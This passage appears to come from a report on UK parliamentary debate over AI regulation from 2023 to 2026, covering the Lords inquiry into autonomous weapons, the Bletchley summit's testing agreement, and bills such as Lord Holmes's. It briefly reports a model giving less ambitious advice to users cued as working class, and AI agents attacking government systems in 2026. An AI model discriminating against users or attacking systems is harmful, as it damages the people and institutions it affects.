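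Clark asked how a one-clause bill requiring regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles would stifle innovation. Donelan replied that regulators had to obey the law anyway, and that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that one aspect of AI. Clark reminded her that the white paper had said this aspect would need a law.

Her point about speed is a good argument for testing models without waiting for a statute. It has little to do with Clark's clause, because the five principles were already written and did not depend on what the next models could do. She first said that the bill was too soon, but by the end of the exchange she was objecting that it would be too small. Clark concluded that she expected a broader law, but she would not say what it would contain or when it would come.

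Graham Stringer, a Labour member, asked about the gap analysis of regulators' powers. Donelan said officials had not done it "as formally" as the committee meant, since the answer might change within months. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, said officials were going through the regulators systematically and mostly finding a need for guidance. Data protection law already requires fairness, for example, so the regulator had to explain how to comply when AI was involved and did not need new powers. That is plausible for data protection, but the government had also admitted doubts about consumer law and tort law in its white paper, and MPs could not judge those without a published analysis. In February 2024, when the government set out its plans in more detail, Clark called its gap analysis a welcome first step (WiredGov, *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*).

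The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report, *Governance of AI*, on 28 May 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved for the July election. *Governance of AI* returned to the twelve challenges and now suggested how policymakers might address them. It stressed how uncertain many of the important questions remained, and directed its recommendations to whoever won the election.

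After Labour won the election, the new government agreed in January 2025 that AI needed its own legislation. It promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Unlike the law in the white paper, this one would place duties on developers.

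### The Lords inquiry into weapons

The Lords appointed their AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 31 January 2023 for a one-year inquiry. In *Proceed with caution* (2023), Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that gave evidence, credits the idea to Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer. Lord Lisvane, a crossbencher and former clerk to the Commons Defence Committee, chaired it. The members included Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour defence secretary, Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former head of the armed forces, and Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who warned the Lords about extinction that July.

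The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions. Drone Wars UK complained that the committee's members all came from the political and military establishment. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a Conservative member and former defence minister, later said he did not understand why so many witnesses from the campaign Stop Killer Robots had appeared.

Houghton gave his own view in the Lords debate of 24 July, while the committee was still some way from its conclusions. He said that much of the evidence was conflicting or short of facts, and that AI offered as many benefits in war as risks, with the benefits including greater precision and fewer casualties. Parallel Parliament's *1 Lord Houghton of Richmond debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation* (2023) records his view that the sensible policy was "to proceed but to do so with caution". He wanted international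 agreements against misuse, national controls on developing and testing weapons, and rules for their use on the battlefield. He worried more about hostile states using AI to spread falsehoods and disrupt national life without starting a war, and thought regulating autonomous weapons was "relatively straightforward" by comparison.

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December. By April 2024, Houghton was asking the government not to let undue caution hold back progress. He told the Lords that month that he had forgotten whether Lisvane had imposed the title or the members had agreed on it.

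### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The committee was surprised that the UK had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. Its summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), quotes the Ministry of Defence's explanation that such terms had "acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation" and that a narrow definition could soon be out of date.

The Ministry of Defence's old guidance reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Army Technology that weapons meeting that standard were unlikely to exist for a long time, if ever. The United States, France and Norway instead based their definitions on the degree of human involvement.

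The committee proposed two definitions. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from its operator. A partially autonomous weapon has some decision-making autonomy in those critical functions.

Whether Phalanx, a naval gun, counts as fully autonomous depends on how the term is defined. Once a crew switches it to automatic, it can detect incoming missiles and fire at them by itself. James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 7 September that Phalanx was not fully autonomous, because a commander has to decide that a threat justifies turning it on. He contrasted it with a weapon that "could just choose to come on and engage" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). His reading would exclude almost every weapon, since almost all of them have someone who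 switches them on. But the committee's definition covers what a weapon does after activation, so Phalanx might well count as fully autonomous, depending on whether shooting down a missile is lethal force. If it does count, ministers would have to reconsider their assurance that the UK has no such weapons.

The government rejected the proposed definitions in February 2024. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (Ministry of Defence, 2024) said that campaigners would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, at a time when Russia was at war in Ukraine. It also objected that the wording described what a system could do but not the controls on it, so a ban might cover a weapon whose operators never let it act autonomously.

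The committee had heard some support for avoiding definitions. The law professor Noam Lubell preferred principles that would apply to any system, whatever its name, and noted that problems could arise before an attack, when software identifies objects (UK Parliament transcript). In the debate of 19 April 2024, Browne criticised the lack of a definition, comparing making policy without one to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret (Parallel Parliament, 2024). He also cited Professor Taddeo, a witness who feared that vague terms would let unscrupulous states build autonomous weapons without calling them that. The Earl of Minto, replying as defence minister, thought such states would use a definition to restrict countries that obeyed the law.

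Minto's worry is a stronger reason for being careful about treaty language than for refusing a provisional definition for British policy, because ministers could change that definition whenever they liked. Without a definition, Parliament cannot check the claim that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons.

### Human control

The committee and the ministry sounded closest on human control. The committee wanted it at every stage, from design to deployment, and especially when a system selects and attacks targets. The ministry accepted this and agreed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. It promised "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", meaning that the type and timing of involvement depend on the weapon and its surroundings. For example, a fast defensive system at sea might have more freedom than a weapon in a crowded city.

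That flexibility makes sense, since a sailor could not approve every shot at an incoming missile in time. But the ministry counts decisions throughout a weapon's life as human involvement, including those about its design and testing, so a weapon could qualify as having plenty of it even if people had very little involvement when it selected a target. The committee had said that a minimum level of human involvement was hard to set because it depends on the operators' training, how well they understand the system, and where and for how long they use it.

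Fairfax asked Cartlidge whether a weapon that complied with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) would still be ruled out if no human was involved. Cartlidge avoided the question, saying that Phalanx did have human involvement.

Weapons that learn after deployment complicate legal review. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes told the committee that a system which taught itself to do something different would have to go through the checks again. The armed forces were looking at how to do this in the field, but were "probably not there yet". Browne asked whether a system that even its builder did not understand could pass. Paul Lincoln, a senior official, replied that people needed to understand how a weapon operates and show that it was reliable, but he did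 not say yes or no. The committee wanted thresholds for repeating a review. The ministry agreed that a material change should lead to another review, but set no threshold.

### Nuclear command and the role of Parliament

The peers' strongest recommendation was that the government lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. They accepted that AI might improve early warning. But it could also leave leaders less time to decide, an enemy could hack it or corrupt its training data, and officials could mistake a statistical correlation for a fact.

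The government rejected the proposed prohibition. It promised to keep human political control of the UK's nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and urged other nuclear states to do the same. This commitment would stop a machine from ordering a launch, but a prime minister with full control could still act on a false warning from an AI system, which was one of the dangers that concerned the committee.

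The committee also wanted Parliament to have enough time and information to examine policy, and warned ministers not to use secrecy to avoid accountability. The ministry said that accountability was of "paramount importance" but proposed no new way for Parliament to hold it to account, beyond sharing information through "appropriate mechanisms". It also would not commit to publishing its annual spending on AI, arguing that AI is built into larger systems and that its cost is as hard to separate as that of the AI in a smartphone. Minto nevertheless gave the Lords figures in April: £115 million on AI research over three years, and perhaps £400 million on activities beyond research.

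The ministry was more receptive to other recommendations. It agreed to train operators in the technology, law and ethics of the systems they used, though not to the level of a software engineer. It accepted that its AI ethics panel should be more open, and by the April debate it had published the minutes of all six meetings. It also promised to keep ownership of defence data and to make AI careers in defence more attractive.

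Lisvane welcomed these commitments and gave the reply "two cheers". He said ministers must adopt a definition if the UK was to be "a more serious player", and that they had made no apparent effort to show how parliamentary accountability would work. He also wanted them to at least lead international efforts towards a nuclear prohibition.

The sharpest disagreement was over international rules. The committee had called for swift agreement on an instrument to prohibit weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law. Lisvane said that reports of Israel using AI to identify targets in Gaza showed how urgent this was. Minto replied that existing law was enough and that a swift agreement would be "a gift to our adversaries". Yet the UK had recently joined other states in telling a UN expert group to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding what form it would take. Another member of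 the committee asked whether ministers would back negotiations on a legally binding agreement by 2026, which the Red Cross and the head of the UN had urged. Hamilton, who had signed the committee's report, was certain that attempts to tighten the law would achieve nothing.

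## Calls for an AI law and the ministers' statements on Bletchley

Backbenchers began asking for an AI law within a month of the white paper, well before Greg Clark's committee did. On 26 April 2023 Mick Whitley, the Labour MP for Birkenhead, opened a Westminster Hall debate on AI and jobs. According to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market* (2023), he read out several paragraphs on the threat to workers and then revealed that ChatGPT had written them. In his own part of the speech, he said that AI could automate 7% of British jobs within five years and as many as 30% within twenty. He compared this with the industrial closures of the 1980s, which still affected Birkenhead.

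The law he wanted would mostly have protected people who kept their jobs. He had brought copies of a manifesto from the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. Under its proposals, employers would have to consult union representatives before adopting AI. Workers would gain stronger protection against discrimination and the right to have human contact, to have a person review high-risk automated decisions, and to disconnect from work.

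On 17 May Whitley introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights) Bill, which built on the manifesto. He used the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech asking for leave to bring in a bill. Whitley's bill lapsed when the session ended in October, without having had a second reading, the first debate on a bill's substance.

A duty to consult would have helped with the problem Matt Warman raised in June, that warehouse workers may never learn what their employer's software has inferred about them. Their union would have heard about the software before the employer introduced it. But fewer than one in four British employees belonged to a union, so many workers would have depended on the individual rights instead.

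Some Conservatives in the debate also wanted firmer rules. Damian Collins, a former technology minister, said developers should have to show that their systems were safe, and that people who found work through apps should keep the rights of employees. Dean Russell proposed a "Turing clause", a law requiring that people know when technology is deceiving them into thinking they are dealing with a real person or business.

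### Risk tiers, a research body and company officers

Darren Jones discussed legislation in his adjournment debate on 22 May. He sorted AI by risk, as the European Union was doing. He rated software that books a restaurant as low risk, and software that does a junior solicitor's work as medium risk because it disrupted jobs. His highest tier included facial recognition that wrongly identifies criminals and chatbots that could help a terrorist build a bomb.

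Jones agreed with ministers that rules should be flexible, and cited the slow progress of the Online Safety Bill as a warning. But he said most existing regulators lacked the capacity and expertise for the role set out for them in the white paper, and called the approach "not fit for purpose", according to StreetGuide's transcript. He wanted Parliament to find a new way of writing laws that allowed effective oversight and flexible enforcement. He did not say what a company in the highest tier would have to do.

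Jones's international proposal was more specific. In April he had asked ministers to bring together Canada, the United States and, as far as possible, China to arrange safe testing of the most advanced AI. Paul Scully replied for the government by describing at length its spending and its work in international bodies. Within six months ministers had carried out much of Jones's international proposal, but none of his domestic ones.

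Lord Ravensdale offered "the bones of an AI Bill" in the Lords on 24 July. It would have put the white paper's five principles into law, given regulators stronger powers and set up a new research organisation, with funding for all of this. He argued that the government could not regulate what it did not understand, so research and regulation had to develop together. His model was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds high-risk research and chooses its own goals. He said that putting the work inside a government department was "simply not going to work". The government set up a research body that autumn, but put it inside a department and did not legislate for it.

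In the same debate Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, proposed that companies have AI officers, an idea he put into a bill four months later. Lord Browne of Ladyton argued that businesses expecting regulation anyway would plan with more confidence if ministers told them what was coming. He also asked how the Prime Minister could shape international law on AI "when our own is still largely hypothetical".

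### The aims of the summit

Michelle Donelan gave Parliament the aims of the summit in a written statement on 19 September, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). There were five:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action
- a process for countries to work together on those risks
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
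- areas for joint research, including how to test what models can do
- examples of how safe AI could do good around the world

The aims did not include new British law, though the second included support for "national and international frameworks". Donelan also reported that the Foundation Model Taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its advisers now included Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

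More than 400 people and organisations had responded to the white paper. Donelan held back the government's reply until after the summit so that the reply could reflect the results. In November she promised it by the end of the year, but it did not appear until February 2024. The summit gave ministers a reason to postpone decisions about domestic regulation, though most of that regulation had little to do with frontier models.

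### What ministers said Bletchley achieved

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, gave evidence to Clark's committee on 8 November, and Donelan made an oral statement to the Commons the next day. Both began with the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed along with the European Union. Clifford called it the first shared statement of what frontier AI was and what risks it carried. The declaration committed its signatories to work together to understand those risks. Clifford told Dawn Butler that it was not a treaty and created no formal obligations, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript.

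The countries also commissioned a report on the state of the science. Bengio would chair the report, which was due in time for another summit in South Korea six months later. Clifford compared the report loosely to the work of the UN's climate panel. Aaron Bell worried that it would be out of date before 28 countries could agree on it. Clifford said the quick deadline was meant to prevent that.

Ministers emphasised that nine companies had agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. The governments were those of the G7, an informal group of rich democracies, plus Singapore, South Korea and Australia. Donelan told MPs that the agreement was "truly a game changer" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

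Clifford gave two reasons for it. Companies did not know enough about the most serious cyber and biological dangers to test properly for national security threats, and they were under growing pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and Clifford doubted that it could wait that long again.

The second reason also supports making the tests compulsory, because a company that might cut its own testing short to beat a rival has the same motive to leave a voluntary scheme. Clifford acknowledged that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered the agreement in good faith.

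Donelan's written account was more cautious than her speech. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) reports that companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and that countries committed to state-led testing "depending on their circumstances". Neither commitment gives a government the right to see a model or to stop its release if the tests go badly.

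The testers would not usually get a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Clifford said they needed the same form of access the public would have. They could test a chatbot by chatting with it, but would need the full model if the company planned to let anyone download it. This approach suits tests of what a member of the public could do with a system, but would reveal less about what a company might do with it in-house.

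China signed the declaration but took no part in the testing agreement. Clifford said there had been no dispute. He explained that the testing was intrusive and suited countries that already cooperated on security, and that Chinese companies did not serve customers outside China. Bell pointed out that Chinese companies could start serving customers abroad, which they later did. By November 2026 a Commons committee was warning that Chinese models, which anyone could download, might become widely embedded in the British economy.

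The AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, would run the tests. It had £100 million up to 2025, and the government promised to keep funding it at that level until the end of the decade. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technologies, said that the companies should not be "marking their own homework". At the summit, the researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the person asking was working class. Mian told Butler that the institute was already operational in many ways, but not fully.

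Several MPs complained about who had been left out of the summit. Richard Thomson of the Scottish National Party said the government had kept the devolved administrations away. Donelan replied that AI was not a devolved matter and that the UK government had represented Scotland. Kevin Brennan asked why the creative industries had not been invited, and Donelan said that a two-day summit on frontier AI could not include everyone.

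### The reasons for waiting

The government's bills for the new session, set out in the King's Speech on 7 November, included one on self-driving vehicles but none on AI in general. Matt Rodda, speaking for Labour two days later, said ministers had found room for a bill on London's pedicabs. He welcomed the institute but wanted binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. He asked how ministers would compel a new company to join the voluntary scheme, and what would stop an existing member from leaving.

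Donelan did not answer either question directly. She said, as she would again to Clark's committee in December, that the next models would arrive before a law could and that ministers did not yet understand the risks well enough. But Labour was not asking her to choose between testing and legislation. A bill started that autumn would have been too late for the next models but could have covered later ones.

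Mian had given Clark's committee a different reason for having no bill. He said officials had "not yet seen evidence" that regulators lacked the powers they needed, and that the Information Commissioner and the competition regulator were already acting on AI. Clark asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop faked videos from disrupting an election. Mian did not know and said the reply to the white paper would deal with it. Officials had therefore not finished checking regulators' powers, which weakened his reason for having no bill.

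Clark said it would be a remarkable coincidence if no regulator's powers needed changing. Mian answered that the law was already changing. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had just gained powers under the Online Safety Act, and a bill on digital markets was in progress. Clark thought this proved his point, because it suggested other regulators would need new powers too.

Clifford made the best case for the government's position. Outside the most capable general-purpose systems, he said, AI mostly changes the scale of a problem rather than its kind. Medicines must be safe and effective whether a person or a machine designs them, so the regulator may need more skilled staff but not a new law. This argument holds for medicines, which companies already need approval to sell, but it is weaker where no regulator has comparable authority, as Clark suspected might be true of election fakes.

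Clark also asked why Britain was moving more slowly than the United States on present risks. President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI, and a draft memorandum would require federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers. Britain's standard for public bodies to report their use of algorithms was voluntary, and Clark said that only six reports had appeared in more than a year. Mian accepted that there was more to do on transparency but denied that Britain was behind.

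### Lord Holmes's bill

Holmes introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the Lords on 22 November 2023, two weeks after the King's Speech. It was a private member's bill of nine clauses.

Clause 1 would have required ministers to create an AI Authority to make sure that existing regulators took account of AI and dealt with it consistently. The authority would have looked for gaps in their responsibilities, reviewed whether existing law was adequate, monitored risks and accredited independent auditors. Much of this list came from the central functions in the white paper. Holmes wanted to move the work out of government and give it a basis in law, though his bill would also have let ministers change the authority's functions or abolish it after consulting.

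Clause 2 set out the principles, starting with the government's own five and adding that businesses should test AI thoroughly and be open about using it. The principles also included that AI should meet the needs of older people, disabled people and people from poorer backgrounds, and that any burden on business should be proportionate to the benefits. The bill placed the duty to have regard to these principles on the new authority. The white paper had envisaged a duty on every regulator, so Holmes's bill was less direct on this point than the government's plan.

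Clause 3 would have required the authority to work with regulators on sandboxes for new products. Clause 4 would have required any business that developed, deployed or used AI to appoint an AI officer, whose duties included ensuring that the business used AI safely and without discrimination. Quoted companies would have had to name the officer in their annual reports. The bill had no exemption for small firms, so a shop that used a chatbot to answer customers' emails would apparently have needed an officer unless ministers added an exemption in the regulations.

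Clause 5 would have had the largest effect on AI developers. Anyone training a model would have to give the authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property used, and assure it that they had consent to use them. Brennan and other defenders of musicians and writers had wanted something like such a record since the Christmas debate of 2022. Companies selling products that used AI would have to label them clearly, give customers any necessary warnings and let customers give or refuse consent beforehand. Businesses would also have to let in accredited auditors.

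Clause 6 required a long-term programme to involve the public. Clause 7 defined AI, which ministers had avoided doing. Clause 8 let ministers create offences and fines through regulations, and clause 9 set out where and when the law would apply.

Most of the bill required ministers to write regulations later. This met the objection that a statute would soon be out of date, but it let a government that did not want an AI law decide how strong the law would be. The bill also did little to address the dangers discussed at Bletchley. Auditors could have examined a frontier developer, but no clause required tests before release or allowed anyone to halt a dangerous model.

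The Lords passed the bill on 10 May 2024. It fell two weeks later when Parliament closed for the general election, before MPs had debated it. Holmes introduced a new version on 4 March 2025, but that also lapsed when the session ended in 2026.

### Labour in government

Labour won the election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, much as Rodda had demanded. The King's Speech of July 2024 mentioned such legislation but named no bill. Ministers repeated the promise in January 2025, but no bill followed.

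MPs returned to the subject in Westminster Hall on 10 December 2025, with Butler in the chair. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, called for a cross-party AI bill and complained that a sandwich faced more regulation than AI companies. He also noted that the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, still depended on companies' goodwill for access to models (UK Parliament, 2025). Chi Onwurah, Clark's Labour successor as chair of the science committee, said the Technology Secretary had promised to legislate where needed but had not committed to an AI bill.

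Pressure for an AI law grew in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents attacked government systems in several countries. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister in Andy Burnham's government, told a Commons committee in a letter of 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Around the same time he said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he argued Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the infrastructure and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. The argument also did not cover models built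 abroad and used in Britain.

On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) he compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which was set up with four inspectors because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison supports his case for expertise, but it also supports his critics, because the 1833 inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, while the institute had no legal right to examine a model.

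The closest thing to an AI law that autumn was an addition to another bill. In a written statement the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan said ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords, could cover AI-driven attacks and loss of control. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that they soon tabled a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise those that refused. Smith, who opposed the clause, objected that Parliament would have only one real chance to debate it, on 26 October. The clause was still narrower than a general AI law, because its powers would reach developers through the essential services that used their models, such as energy companies.

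Two weeks after that date, a committee of MPs chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne agreed a report that found there was still no legislative framework for frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps, including no statutory powers to examine models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. The committee also wanted developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm. It warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models. Rodda had asked Donelan about this three years earlier.

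As of early December 2026, the UK had no general AI law and ministers had announced no bill for one. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected both a new law on frontier AI and a legal duty to test models before release. He feared that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Donelan had said that ministers did not yet know enough to legislate. Her reason should weaken as the institute learns more, while Reynolds's could last as long as the best models come from abroad.

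Byrne maintained that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Smith cites, gives some idea of how this might affect access to AI models. Developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union, which has an AI Act, compared with the United States. The difference is modest, and some of it may come from the EU's other rules on data and competition. A British law might also delay or prevent more releases than the EU's, because companies would give up a much smaller market by staying away.
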